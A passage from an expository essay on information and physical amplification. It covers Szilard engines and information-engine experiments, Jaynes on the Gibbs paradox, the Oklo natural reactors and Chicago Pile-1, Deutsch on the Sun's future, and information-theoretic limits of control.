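0.9 × 0.59 kT − 0.1 × 1.61 kT ≈ 0.37 kT,

which is 0.53 times kT ln 2. The phone line with the same error rate delivered 0.53 bits. The match is no accident: the most that an agent can gain on average is kT ln 2 for each bit of mutual information between its reading and the gas.

### Erasing the memory

Szilard accepted that some step in the cycle must produce enough entropy to save the second law, but he did not identify which one. According to *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves, 2025), Léon Brillouin later attributed the entropy to acquiring the information. Rolf Landauer then showed that erasing information unavoidably releases heat, and Charles Bennett used this to complete the explanation. An agent can in principle measure while producing arbitrarily little entropy, because a measurement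 only copies the molecule's state into a blank memory. At the end of the cycle the box is back in its initial state, but the memory still contains "left" or "right".

The work needed to clear the memory follows from Szilard's calculation. The memory can be another box with one molecule, where the left half stands for 0 and the right half for 1. To reset it to 0 whatever it holds, the agent removes the partition and pushes the molecule into the left half with a piston. This is the engine's expansion in reverse, so it takes at least kT ln 2 of work, which the box gives off as heat. The agent could avoid this work by looking first and moving the molecule only if it was on the right, but it would then have to erase the record of what it saw.

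Erasure takes the memory from two possible states to one, so by Liouville's theorem the number of possible states of the surroundings must at least double, whatever mechanism is used.

An agent with a large blank memory can put off using energy to erase its records. With a terabyte free, it could run Szilard's engine eight trillion times at room temperature and collect about 23 billionths of a joule before it had to erase anything.

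### Engines that run on measurements

Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues built the first working version of Szilard's idea (*Information heat engine*, 2010). They joined two plastic beads, each 287 nanometres across, and pinned the pair to a glass surface so that it could only rotate. An electric field gave the rotation an energy profile like a spiral staircase, rising about 1.1 kT per full turn, with barriers of about 3 kT between steps. Random knocks from water molecules moved the beads up or down a step, more often down.

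Every 44 milliseconds, a computer checked the beads' angle through a camera. If they had wandered into a chosen region, the computer switched the field so that they would probably settle on the next step up. With the shortest delay between reading and switching, 1.1 milliseconds, the beads climbed the staircase. With long delays they went down it, because the reading was out of date by the time the computer acted.

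The beads were in the chosen region about 6 per cent of the time, so each reading provided about 0.32 bits, which could yield at most 0.22 kT. In each cycle the beads gained 0.062 kT more than the work the field did on them, or 28 per cent of that limit. This does not count the energy used by the equipment, which Toyabe and colleagues regard as the demon. If the camera and computer drew 100 watts, they used over 10²² times as much energy as the beads gained.

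Koski, Maisi and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental realization of a Szilard engine with a single electron*, came much closer to the limit. They used two tiny metal islands, cooled to about a tenth of a degree above absolute zero, and one extra electron that could tunnel between them. A detector showed which island the electron was on. The controller quickly changed a voltage to trap it there, then slowly returned the voltage to its starting value while the electron took heat from the metal. Over 2,944 cycles, the engine extracted an average of 0.75 kT ln 2 of work per cycle, and about 0.9 kT ln 2 in the cycles where the feedback worked correctly. At this temperature, kT ln 2 is about 10⁻²⁴ joules. Without a measurement, the controller would have trapped the electron correctly only half the time, and each cycle would have consumed an average of 1.55 kT ln 2 of work.

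The engine in *Piston-Like Information Engine I* (Goerlich, Pollack and colleagues, 2025) runs on something closer to a gas. Eight silica beads, each 2 micrometres across, drift in liquid inside a square drawn by a laser beam. The beam repels the beads, so it acts as a wall. The engine moves the left wall inwards only when the strip beside it is empty, so the wall never pushes on a bead. The beads then have less room and press harder on the walls.

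The team recorded the box for an hour at each of a series of sizes, rather than compressing it continuously. Halving the area stores 7.26 kT of energy. Eight beads of no size would store less, 8 ln 2 or 5.5 kT, because real beads take up some of the room. To get work out, the team removed the left wall so that the beads spread out and pushed a larger particle. Over six repeats, this yielded 3.16 kT after the team subtracted the drift that occurred with no beads in the box.

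The stored energy depends on the width of the strip. A narrow strip is nearly always empty, but moving the wall across it gains little. A wide strip gains more but is rarely empty. If p is the chance that the strip is empty, then the average gain per look is about

−kT p ln p,

whatever the number of beads. This is largest when p is 1/e, or 37 per cent, where it comes to 0.37 kT.

The efficiency of the most recent engine depends partly on what its builders count as input. Wei, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Demonstration of a Measurement-Feedback Quantum Information Engine*, used a single calcium ion with two energy levels. Measuring the ion disturbs it and gives it energy, so the measurement replaces the hot source in an ordinary engine. Depending on the outcome, the next step either extracts work or cools the ion. The engine converted 59.1 per cent of its input into work,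 whereas a standard cycle with the same energy levels would convert 50 per cent.

However, reading out the ion's state heats the ion. The team therefore recorded how often each outcome occurred, then cooled the ion and prepared it again in the matching state before applying the next step. They included the minimum energy needed for erasure in the efficiency but did not erase a memory. Wei and colleagues name an engine that measures, acts and resets its own memory in real time as a goal for later work.

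### What one bit is worth

kT ln 2 is a tiny amount of energy by everyday standards. It would lift a one-milligram grain of sand by less than the width of a proton. An agent would need about 3.6 × 10²³ bits, or 45 billion terabytes, to warm a 250-gram cup of coffee by one degree. *The Demon Hidden Behind Life's Ultra-Energy-Efficient Information Processing* (2025) estimates that a standard logic circuit uses about 10⁻¹⁵ joules per bit operation, roughly 350,000 times the kT ln 2 that the bit could yield.

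If a demon could confine all 2.5 × 10²² molecules in a litre of air to half the box without pushing on any of them, it would store about 70 joules, enough to lift a 7 kg weight by a metre. The chance of one half being empty at any moment is 1 in 2 to the power 2.5 × 10²², so the demon could not simply wait for that to happen. Using the optical piston with the best strip width, it could advance the wall by a few billionths of the width of a proton after each successful look. It would need about 5 × 10²² looks, which would take 1.5 million years at a billion looks per second. Erasing the yes-or-no records would then take at least 130 joules, nearly twice the energy stored.

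These figures limit the energy an agent can draw from microscopic detail, but not the effects that detail can have, because an amplifier gets the energy for those effects from its own power supply.

### Entropy and the experimenter's controls

A demon that can track individual molecules can extract work from a box of gas that yields none to an engineer with only a pressure gauge. Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, argued that such cases are normal, and that two people can assign the same gas different entropies without either being wrong.

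The paradox concerns mixing. Suppose a box has half a mole of one gas on the left and half a mole of another on the right, at the same temperature and pressure. When someone removes the partition, the gases mix and the entropy rises by R ln 2, where R is the gas constant. The increase is the same however similar the gases are, but if they are identical, the entropy doesn't rise at all. It seems odd that an arbitrarily small difference between the gases should produce the full increase.

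Jaynes found the answer in an early work by the American physicist J. Willard Gibbs. A thermodynamic state is a short list of quantities the experimenter has chosen to measure or control, such as volume and temperature. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit the list, so it depends on the list. When gases of different kinds mix, restoring the original state means returning each kind to its own side. When the gases are the same kind, the experimenter only has to put the partition back. The jump comes from this difference in what "restore" means, not from any abrupt change in the molecules.

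Jaynes illustrated this with an invented story. Suppose that argon comes in two varieties that nobody can yet tell apart. Today's chemists correctly predict all their measurements by assuming that mixing two samples of argon leaves the entropy unchanged. Then someone discovers a material, which Jaynes calls Whifnium, that lets only the second variety through. If the two varieties start on opposite sides of a box, an experimenter can now put a Whifnium piston between them. The second variety passes through the piston freely, while the first pushes it along and expands into the whole box. A piston made of another material, which lets only the first variety through, extracts work from the second variety in the same way. Together the two pistons yield RT ln 2, or about 1,730 joules per mole at 300 K. Thermodynamics predicts this amount of work from the entropy of mixing, and it equals the work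 from one Szilard cycle for every atom.

An onlooker who doesn't know about the two varieties sees argon with the same temperature, pressure and volume before and after, and 1,730 joules of heat turned entirely into work, which looks like a violation of the second law. Someone who knows about them sees that the entropy of the argon rose by as much as that of the surroundings fell. Jaynes concluded that the second law rules out only entropy decreases that people can produce reliably using the quantities on their chosen list. An apparent violation is a sign that an unlisted quantity is involved.

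In this picture, the demon is an agent that keeps a record of every molecule. Jaynes noted that nobody could separate two samples of the same gas after mixing without having followed the path of every molecule. Likewise, according to *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle* (2026), someone who knows which side each particle came from can extract work from mixing identical gases.

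The owner of the Whifnium piston relies on a general regularity, that all atoms of one kind pass through, and needs no record of any individual atom. The tracker, however, relies on details of particular molecules. Recording even one bit for each would require 6 × 10²³ bits per mole, and erasing them would take at least 1,730 joules, which is the entire gain.

### For and against Jaynes

Jaynes's view has modern defenders. *Are Entropy Bounds Epistemic?* (2023) traces the tradition back to Maxwell and quotes the philosopher Wayne Myrvold, who holds that entropy "must be relativized to the means we have available" for learning about systems and manipulating them.

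Yadin, Morris and Adesso (2020), in *Mixing indistinguishable systems leads to a quantum Gibbs paradox*, worked out the argument for two observers. Their particles have a position and a two-valued label, called spin, that distinguishes the gases. An informed observer can use the label, while an ignorant one can act only on positions. In classical physics, as Jaynes described, the ignorant observer gets no more work from two different gases than from one.

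In quantum physics, the ignorant observer can extract more work than in classical physics. The joint quantum state of identical particles must keep a fixed symmetry when any two of them change places, which links the pattern of positions to the pattern of spins. The positions therefore carry a trace of the difference between the gases. With many particles in a large enough space, the ignorant observer can extract as much work as the informed one. But this requires very delicate joint operations on all the particles, which no laboratory could do with an ordinary gas. The result supports Jaynes's emphasis on control and shows that an experimenter's controls can allow more than they seem to.

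Critics object to making entropy depend on what anyone knows. *On the foundations of thermodynamics* (2007) asks why an observer's information should matter to nature, and offers foundations that do not mention an observer. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) defends Ludwig Boltzmann's older account, in which the entropy of an isolated system really does rise with time, and counts Jaynes among those who wrongly doubted it. Shalizi and Moore make the sharpest objection in *What Is a Macrostate?* If entropy only measures ignorance, they write, then an ice cube melts when someone becomes ignorant enough about it, which is absurd.

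Ice melts in warm air because far more arrangements of the molecules in the ice and air look like a puddle than look like an ice cube. Jaynes did not need the idea that ignorance makes things happen. The molecules move in the same way whoever is watching, so someone who knew every position and velocity would see the same puddle form. That person could do more about it, though, and on Jaynes's account the entropy an experimenter assigns represents what the experimenter can do. He compared this to fishing. The number of fish people catch is an objective fact, yet it depends on what they know about fish.

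The experimenter also cannot choose some features of entropy. By the third law of thermodynamics, all materials share the same zero of entropy. *Information, order, complexity, and entropy in materials including biological systems* (2026) points out that if chemists set the zero separately for each substance, their predictions of where chemical reactions settle would disagree with the standard data. But the shared zero does not determine which differences to count. Standard tables usually leave out the entropy of mixing isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses, because ordinary reactions barely separate them. An engineer who separates isotopes has to include it.

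The paradox is less severe for work than for entropy. *Work and entropy of mixing in isolated quantum systems* (2025) describes a calculation by Allahverdyan and Nieuwenhuizen showing that the work an experimenter can extract falls smoothly to zero as the two gases become more alike.

### Which variables the dynamics pick out

Shalizi and Moore reject both purely subjective and purely objective accounts of the large-scale variables. If the world alone fixed the right variables, there would be one correct level of description, but engineers successfully describe the same fluid either by its overall temperature and pressure or by how its density and flow vary from place to place.

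In Shalizi and Moore's account, the observer starts with a set of readings to predict, and the system's physical behaviour determines the states. Two possible histories of readings belong to the same state whenever they give the same odds for every future reading, so knowing the current state is as good for prediction as knowing the entire history. They show that this is the smallest set of states that allows predictions this good, and that it is unique. The proof of the Telephone Theorem similarly replaces a layer with the beliefs it supports.

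The method can add variables or remove them. It adds one for a magnet, whose response to a magnetic field depends on the fields it has been in before. The present field alone is not enough to predict the response, but the field and the present magnetisation together are. The method removes a variable for some liquid crystals, whose rod-shaped molecules have no difference between head and tail, so which way each one points is pure chance. It removes every variable for a litre of gas that someone checks only once a year. The gas mixes so thoroughly between checks that the last pressure reading doesn't help predict the next, which puts the observer in the same position as Wentworth's person with the tenth digit.

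Shalizi and Moore give figures for a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature, pressure and number of atoms. The only large-scale quantity that can still vary is the internal energy, and its current value contains 33.3 bits of information. Of these, 28.9 bits, or 87 per cent, help to predict the value a millisecond later. A full microscopic description takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, but only half of them help to predict the microscopic state a nanosecond later, and practically none help to predict it a millisecond later. Internal energy is therefore, in an objective sense, a better variable than the list of atoms.

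However, it is better for an observer who wants to predict energy. For someone who can follow every atom and wants to predict their paths over the next nanosecond, the same method starts from different readings and gives a different set of states. Shalizi and Moore write that every question has a definite answer, "but Nature has no preferred questions". This is close to the point on which Soto and Wentworth agreed, but it adds that two observers who start from the same readings and the same interest will arrive at the same variables.

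The observer in this account only watches, but a demon also changes how the gas behaves. *An Undergraduate Reading Of*, a commentary on another of Jaynes's essays, quotes the principle that if a large-scale result is reproducible, any microscopic details that differed each time must be irrelevant to it. Details outside the experimenter's control usually differ each time, which is why engineers can ignore the positions of molecules. An agent that tracks molecules and acts on what it finds can make some of those details matter. In an engine like the optical piston, the wall moves only if eight drifting beads happen to leave a strip empty. An hour later the beads have drifted elsewhere, but anyone can still see whether the wall has moved.

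## Nuclear fission with and without engineers

An engine that tracks molecules has to keep measuring them, and at room temperature it gains very little energy per bit of information. A single neutron in a nuclear reactor can release about eleven billion times as much energy, without anyone having to track particles. Reactors have also run without any agent. The oldest known ones operated in uranium ore in what is now Gabon, nearly two billion years before Enrico Fermi's team built the first artificial reactor in Chicago in 1942.

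### The reproduction factor

When a slow neutron enters a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus usually splits. This releases about 200 million electronvolts and, on average, 2.4 new neutrons, which can split other nuclei. The incoming neutron carried about a fortieth of an electronvolt, so the fission releases about 8 billion times as much energy as the neutron brought in. That energy comes from the nucleus, which had stored it since before the Earth formed.

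Most of the new neutrons never cause another fission. Some escape from the material, and impurities, water or the commoner isotope uranium-238 absorb others. The reproduction factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. Starting from N₀ neutrons, the number after n generations is

N = N₀kⁿ.

If a reactor starts with 1,000 neutrons and k is 0.99, they have almost certainly died out after 1,000 generations. If k is 1.0006, there are about 1,800 after 1,000 generations and 400,000 after 10,000. If k is 1.01, there are 21 million after 1,000 generations. The electrons in a Geiger tube also multiply exponentially, but there each electron always frees more, whereas a small change in a reactor can move k from one side of 1 to the other.

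Uranium also produces its own stray neutrons, because a few nuclei split spontaneously. When k is below 1, each stray neutron starts a chain that eventually dies out. The chain contains 1 + k + k² + … neutrons on average, which equals 1/(1 − k), or 100 neutrons at k = 0.99 and 1,000 at k = 0.999. At k = 1 the chain sustains itself, and engineers call the reactor critical.

### The reactors at Oklo

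In 1972 a worker at a French nuclear fuel plant noticed that some uranium contained slightly less uranium-235 than normal. The isotope made up 0.717 per cent of the sample, compared with 0.720 per cent elsewhere in the Earth's crust, on the Moon and in meteorites (Meshik, 2005, *The Workings of an Ancient Nuclear Reactor*). Investigators traced the uranium to the Oklo mine in Gabon, where one part of the deposit was missing about 200 kg of uranium-235.

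The ore also contained products of fission, including neodymium. Fission does not produce neodymium-142, which makes up 27 per cent of the atoms in ordinary neodymium but only 1.4 per cent in an Oklo sample listed in *Oklo reactors and implications for nuclear science* (Davis, Gould and Sharapov, 2014). Counts of the reactor zones in the area range from fifteen to seventeen. The best estimate of their age is 1.95 billion years, give or take 40 million.

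Such a reactor could not start today. Uranium-235 decays about six times faster than uranium-238, so its share of natural uranium was higher in the past. At the time of Oklo it was about 3.5 per cent, the level to which engineers now enrich fuel for many power stations. At today's share, according to *Neutron Moderation in the Oklo Natural Reactor*, an even mixture of natural uranium and ordinary water can reach a k of at most 0.838, however large it is. A million neutrons in such a mixture would fall to less than one in about 80 generations.

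The chemist Paul Kuroda had worked out the other requirements in 1956, using the theory Fermi developed for artificial reactors. The deposit had to be more than about two thirds of a metre thick, or too many neutrons would escape. It needed water to slow the neutrons, because slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235, and it had to be nearly free of elements such as boron that absorb them. Oklo met all these conditions. Cyanobacteria also helped form the deposit. About 2.2 billion years ago, the oxygen they produced converted uranium into a form that dissolves in water, which let it travel and collect in rich deposits.

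The reactors consumed more than five tonnes of uranium-235 and released about 15 gigawatt-years of energy. *Record of Cycling Operation of the Natural Nuclear Reactor* (Meshik, Hohenberg and Pravdivtseva, 2004) divides this energy by an estimated running time of 150,000 years to get an average power of about 100 kilowatts. If they ran for 300,000 years, the average would be half that. *Fundamental constants* (2024) gives a range of 10 to 50 kilowatts.

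Water probably kept the reaction from running away. As fission heated the rock, the water turned to steam and escaped, so fewer neutrons slowed down and k fell below 1. The rock then cooled, water seeped back and the reaction started again. Simulations of two of the zones, with water in place, give a k of about 1.03. The reactors presumably never reached that value, because the water returned gradually and the rock would have heated up soon after k passed 1.

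The evidence for this cycle is xenon gas in tiny grains of aluminium phosphate. Fission produces most of this xenon indirectly, through radioactive tellurium and iodine. Xenon-136 forms within minutes, xenon-134 mostly within a few hours, and xenon-132 only after days. The grains contained much less xenon-136 and xenon-134 than fission should have left. Meshik and colleagues concluded that the heat of each active period drove off the xenon that formed early. The slower-decaying tellurium and iodine stayed behind, and the growing grains captured them as the rock cooled. The measurements best matched a reactor that ran for 30 minutes and then stopped for 2.5 hours. If it kept to that schedule for 150,000 years, it went through more than 400 million cycles.

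Those times are less certain than the cycle itself. Meshik and colleagues adjusted two unknown times to match two xenon ratios, so the match did not test the times. A third ratio fits only if 37 per cent of the iodine-129 later leaked away, which is plausible because its compounds dissolve in water and its half-life is 16 million years. Kuroda had earlier estimated a pause of 2.5 to 3 hours, but he assumed that the reactor ran for much longer than it paused. Another proposal was that the reaction moved slowly through the ore as it burned up the elements that absorb neutrons. This may also have happened, but it would have been far too slow to separate isotopes that form minutes and days apart.

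### Twenty-eight minutes in Chicago

Fermi's team built Chicago Pile-1 in a squash court under the stands of a university football field. It was a stack of 57 layers of graphite bricks, many with lumps of uranium inside. Graphite slows neutrons and absorbs far fewer of them than water does, so the team could use natural uranium. According to the Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*, the pile was meant to answer questions about the design of much larger reactors, which would make plutonium for the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb.

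The builders knew in advance roughly when the pile would become critical. Every night they put indium foil near its centre, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, divided the square of the pile's effective radius by this reading to get a number that must reach zero at the critical size. This number was 390 at the fifteenth layer, 149 at the thirty-sixth and 9.5 at the fifty-fourth. The trend suggested that the pile would become critical at the fifty-sixth layer, and the team stopped building after the fifty-seventh.

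The finished pile had a k of about 1.0006 with all its neutron absorbers removed. An endless stack of the same materials would have had a k of about 1.054, so roughly five neutrons in every hundred escaped through the surface. The absorbers were strips of cadmium or boron steel that slid into slots in the pile, and any one cadmium strip could stop the reaction.

The operators could move the strips by hand because some neutrons are released late. A neutron in a graphite pile lasts about a thousandth of a second. If every neutron came out at the moment of fission, a k of 1.0006 would have doubled the power every 1.2 seconds. But fission fragments release about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons an average of about 13 seconds after the fission. These delayed neutrons raise the average time between generations to nearly a tenth of a second and the doubling time to about a minute and a half, compared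 with the minute or so that Fermi measured.

Without its delayed neutrons, the pile would have had a k of about 0.994 and the reaction would have died out, so the power could rise only as fast as those neutrons arrived. If k had gone above about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons alone would have sustained the chain reaction, and no one could have moved a strip in time.

The pile's power changed even more slowly near the critical position. With a strip one centimetre too far out, the power took about four hours to double, according to the U.S. Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. An operator held it steady by moving a strip a centimetre or two every so often, mainly to make up for changes in air pressure, since the nitrogen in air absorbs neutrons. The operator had to keep correcting an error that grew by itself, as in a chaotic system, but this error grew slowly enough to follow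 on a dial.

On 2 December 1942 Fermi had the last strip pulled out in stages, breaking for lunch after an automatic rod, set to trip at too low a level, slammed into the pile. The reaction became self-sustaining at 3:25 p.m. and reached about half a watt. It ended 28 minutes later. According to the Department of Energy, Fermi ordered the emergency rod in, but according to his own report, the automatic safety device stopped the reaction. Ten days later the team ran the pile at about 200 watts and went no higher, to keep the radiation outside the building well below the level they considered safe.

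Oklo's average power of 100 kilowatts was 200,000 times that of the Chicago pile on its first day. Oklo probably made more than two tonnes of plutonium-239, nearly all of which decayed or split where it lay. The amplification followed the same law in both places, and both depended on something to bring k back down. Ore, water and heat determined when the reaction in Gabon started and how far it went, while in Chicago people decided both because they wanted to use the result.

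### What all uranium-235 nuclei have in common

Fermi's team did not need to know anything about any particular nucleus. The uranium in the pile gave off roughly half a million stray neutrons every second, and Fermi added no other source. At a k of 0.999, one of these neutrons would have led to about 1,000 neutrons, a tiny share of the total. If a particular nucleus had split a minute later, the instrument needles would have moved in practically the same way.

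The team needed a general regularity, a fact that holds for everything of a given kind. About 85 per cent of uranium-235 nuclei that absorb a slow neutron split, and they release the same average number of neutrons wherever they are. A laboratory could measure the 85 per cent to within one per cent of its value by observing about 1,700 absorptions. A gram of natural uranium contains 1.8 × 10¹⁹ nuclei of uranium-235, so any laboratory could have enough for the measurement. Soviet physicists started a similar pile in Moscow in December 1946 with different uranium. Their intelligence from the American project would have been useless if their nuclei had behaved differently.

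Oklo provides evidence that such regularities also hold over very long times. Samarium-149 absorbs slow neutrons very strongly, because a neutron with about 0.097 electronvolts has the right energy to form an excited state of samarium-150. *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) reports that ordinary samarium has about 0.9 atoms of samarium-149 for each atom of samarium-147, whereas Oklo ore has about 0.02, because neutrons used up the rest. The energy required depends on a delicate balance of forces. Davis and colleagues review estimates that a change of one part in ten million in the strength of the electromagnetic force would shift this energy by about 0.1 electronvolts. The ore therefore suggests that this strength has barely changed in two billion years. Davis and colleagues found a flaw in the standard derivation, and they trust it only for the rough size of the effect.

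The regularity fits Wentworth's idea of a summary for the same reason the speed of a turning gear does. Different people can work it out from different small samples of uranium and get the same answer. It also accounts for nearly everything that separate samples have in common. An observer who already knows the rate learns nothing about a lump in Moscow by watching a lump in Chicago. The same laws apply to the uranium in both places, so this information did not have to travel between them, unlike the light from a dust grain.

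A detail such as which nucleus split at 3:25 is available only near that nucleus. Other nuclei contain no information about it, and the fragments of the split nucleus soon become indistinguishable from billions of others. A detector can make one such event known far away, but only to people with access to its record. The Oklo ore has preserved the total number of fissions for two billion years, but almost nothing about the order in which the atoms split. An engineer could not design a reactor around such a detail, because the next reactor would contain different atoms.

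### Deutsch's argument about the Sun

Engineers can work out from a general regularity what they can build, but not whether anyone will build it. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), the physicist David Deutsch argues that this gap limits what astronomers can predict about the Sun. According to the standard theory of stars, the Sun will shine steadily for about another five billion years, then swell to about a hundred times its present diameter and destroy the Earth.

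Deutsch's argument adds three premises. The first is that no known law of physics prevents intelligent beings from changing the Sun's future colour, which in broad terms would require removing matter from it. The second is that our descendants may still be here and may want to do this. The third is that whether they do will depend on what they know and what they choose. So nobody can predict the Sun's colour in ten billion years without taking a position on the future of knowledge. Deutsch writes that the colour depends on politics, economics and the outcomes of wars, but not on the geology of Venus or the craters on the Moon.

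The premise about physics is stronger than it may sound. Permanently removing a kilogram from the Sun's surface takes about 1.9 × 10¹¹ joules, so removing a tenth of the Sun's mass would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in three million years. Spread over five billion years, the power needed is less than a thousandth of the Sun's output, but about ten billion times what humanity uses today.

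It is not unusual for small things to have large effects of this kind. Deutsch points out that the human race weighed about ten million tonnes in the third century BC, when it built a Great Wall weighing about three hundred million tonnes. Plants and microbes produced the oxygen in the air, which weighs about a thousand trillion tonnes. Oklo is another example, because a geologist who considered only the physics and chemistry of a lifeless Earth would have had no reason to expect that much oxygen, and so would have been wrong about where the uranium would collect.

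Deutsch considers the objection that intelligent life may destroy itself long before it can control a star. He replies that no law of physics implies this pessimism. It is a theory about human affairs, so an astronomer who relies on it is taking a position on the future of knowledge. To leave life out of astronomy altogether, the astronomer would have to be equally pessimistic about every other intelligent species in the universe.

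This reply shows that the astronomer is making an assumption, but the assumption may matter very little. Any forecast about something that isn't isolated assumes that nothing outside will interfere. The usual forecast for the Sun also assumes that no other star will hit it. If the chance that anyone will ever alter the Sun is one in a million, even a complete history of the future would add on average only about 0.00002 bits to what the astronomer already knows from physics about whether the Sun will become a red giant. If the chance is one in ten, it would add 0.47 bits.

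So the argument depends on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate. Deutsch expects our descendants to control the Sun eventually. But he accepts that observations so far are consistent with there being no intelligent life outside the solar system, so astronomers have no example of an altered star. His conclusion that the Sun's future depends on what people do holds despite the objection. His stronger suggestion, that astronomers will get the future of stars wrong if they ignore life, is right only if the probability is more than tiny.

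If people do alter the Sun, they will rely on regularities that physicists in any galaxy could discover. Those physicists could not work out from the regularities alone whether life on Earth had survived, so they would have to look. A Sun that was still yellow in ten billion years would suggest that somebody had intervened, but they could learn almost nothing from it about the wars and decisions that had led to the intervention.

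## Whether agents create new channels or use existing ones

If people ever keep the Sun yellow, they will do it with existing energy and physical laws. The same is true of the detector, the memory cell, the steered chaotic system, the tracked gas and the reactor. These cases differ in how much people choose and in how long the result lasts.

| Case | Small difference | What supplies the gain | What selects it | How the result lasts | Can someone aim it? |
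|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle detector | One fast particle entering a gas | High-voltage supply | The builder, through the window, coating and voltage | Logbook or computer memory | At a kind of particle, but not at a chosen atom |
| Memory cell | About 70,000 electrons | The chip's power supply | Whoever writes the bit | Refresh every 64 or 32 milliseconds | Yes, at any address |
| Steered chaotic system | A nudge of a fraction of a per cent | The system's own motion | The controller; with no controller, every difference grows | Repeated measurement and correction | Yes, while measurement continues |
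| Tracked gas | Which side a molecule is on, or whether a strip is empty | Heat from the surroundings, at most kT ln 2 per bit | The controller | Position of a wall or weight | Yes, if the reading is recent |
| Nuclear reactor | One neutron, or a small movement of an absorber | Energy stored in nuclei | Water and heat at Oklo, operators in Chicago | Only totals last, as in the Oklo ore | At a power level, but not at a chosen nucleus |

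Gain can occur without an agent. The natural reactor at Oklo ran by itself, chaotic motion magnifies small errors, and rod cells responded to single photons long before anyone built a Geiger tube. Agents matter because they choose which small difference counts and arrange for the result to last. The tracked gas has hardly any gain, so the position of its wall affects distant things only if something with its own power supply responds to it.

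### Two coins and an agent

The two secretly tossed coins are a small example of what an agent can add. Heads count as 1 and tails as 0. X is the coin someone wants to know about, and N is the other coin, which acts as noise. The announcement Y is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match.

X has a decisive influence on Y, because turning X over always changes Y. But suppose Y is 1. Either X is 1 and N is 0, or X is 0 and N is 1, and these are equally likely. The odds are also even if Y is 0. Seeing Y therefore leaves the uncertainty about X at a full bit:

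I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = 1 − 1 = 0.

Now an agent who can see N turns Y over whenever N is 1, which produces Y′. When N is 0, Y already equals X, and when N is 1, turning Y over makes it equal X. Y′ equals X in all four cases, so I(X;Y′) is 1 bit, and someone who sees only Y′ knows how the first coin landed.

The agent only brought Y and N together, without changing any law of nature or looking at X. If it misreads N one time in ten, Y′ is wrong one time in ten, and the information about X falls to 0.53 bits, the same amount the reading provides about N.

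Astronomers similarly correct for turbulent air, which blurs a star's image. Some large telescopes measure the distortion of a reference star's light hundreds of times a second and bend a mirror to cancel it. Cryptographers use the same arithmetic to hide information. In a one-time pad, the sender combines each bit of a message with a random bit N. An eavesdropper who intercepts the result, Y, learns nothing about the message's content, but a recipient with a copy of N can recover all of it.

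The correction works only if the agent can find out N. For the sixteenth billiard ball, N includes the player's aim to better than a billionth of a radian and the position of everyone else in the room. Nobody can collect that much detail, so nobody can learn about a spectator from their influence on the ball.

### How much a reading is worth

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd proved a limit on what a controller can gain from its measurements. In their simplest example, a controller can either flip a bit or leave it alone. Suppose the bit is 1 one time in ten, so its entropy is 0.47 bits. A controller that cannot see the bit cannot reduce this entropy. Flipping the bit every time swaps the odds but leaves the entropy the same, and flipping it at random increases the entropy. A controller that can see the bit can turn every 1 into a 0, which removes all 0.47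 bits.

In general, each bit of information a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit more than the best controller that gathers none. Touchette and Lloyd compare a controller that gathers information to Maxwell's demon. Their limit explains why OGY control needs a minimum number of bits per step. While the logistic map stays chaotic, it amplifies small uncertainties whichever available nudge the controller applies, so a controller without a sensor can't keep them from growing.

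Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, describe a controller as a pair of channels. A sensor channel runs from the system to the controller, and an actuation channel runs from the system's old state to its new one. A handbrake has only the actuation channel, because it does the same thing whatever the car is doing. A controller with a sensor uses the reading to choose among such fixed actions.

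Reducing uncertainty about a variable does not by itself make that variable carry information about anything else. A device that always set the announcement to 0 would remove all uncertainty about the announcement without using a sensor, but nobody could learn anything about X from it.

Wentworth once conjectured a similar limit on how much an agent can make distant things reflect its goals. Suppose an agent is given a random goal, and an onlooker tries to infer the goal from the outcome. The number of bits the onlooker learns about the goal measures the agent's control. Wentworth conjectured that an agent that observes N extra bits gains at most N bits of control.

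He soon found a counterexample, with help from commenters. In it, a store accepts a new million-bit message only with the right 50-bit password. An agent without the password has about one chance in 10¹⁵ of guessing it, so each attempt gets about a billionth of a bit through on average, while an agent that has read the password gets all million bits through.

This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's limit, as long as the baseline is the most that any blind action could achieve from any starting conditions. Those include the case where the password happens to match the blind guess, in which a blind action can also replace a million unknown bits with known ones.

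Telephone numbers have the same property. Ten digits contain about 33 bits, and dialing them correctly opens a line that carries 64,000 bits per second on a traditional digital exchange. A small detail in an agent's memory can thus determine whether a large amount of other information gets through.

### New laws, new routes and new information

A "new channel" could mean a new law of nature, a new physical route, or more usable information at some place. None of the cases involves a new law. Electrons multiply in a Geiger tube as they would in the same gas and field anywhere else, and uranium in the Chicago reactor fissioned under the same laws as uranium in the natural reactor at Oklo.

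Agents create new channels. Before someone puts a counter beside a radium atom, nothing connects the atom's decay to a logbook or a telephone. The counter, the wire and the logbook keep the effect in a few variables that people can read.

Natural channels can also carry information a long way. One commenter on Wentworth's theorem gave the example of looking at a century-old photograph of a star. If the star is ten light years away, the information has taken 110 years to reach the viewer, and the commenter counted this as two hops. Wentworth replied that each hop contains many layers, because the light had to cross all the space in between and the photograph could have faded or burned at any time. Each hop feels like a single step because almost no information is lost at each layer. The light crossed space without anyone's help, but the information survived the next hundred years because someone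 took the photograph and kept it.

An existing channel can sometimes provide new usable information. Ditto's magnetic ribbon responded to weak fields even before an observer could tell from its motion what anyone had chosen. As with the coins, the influence already existed, and the controller's readings turned it into information.

The reactors support a more limited claim. When an operator moves a strip, someone watching the needles can learn what the operator decided, but not which nucleus split.

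Someone at the far end of a telephone line receives information that would not have reached them without agents. Agents can collect, copy and protect information about a past event, but they cannot add to what exists in the world as a whole.

### Layers that include the agent

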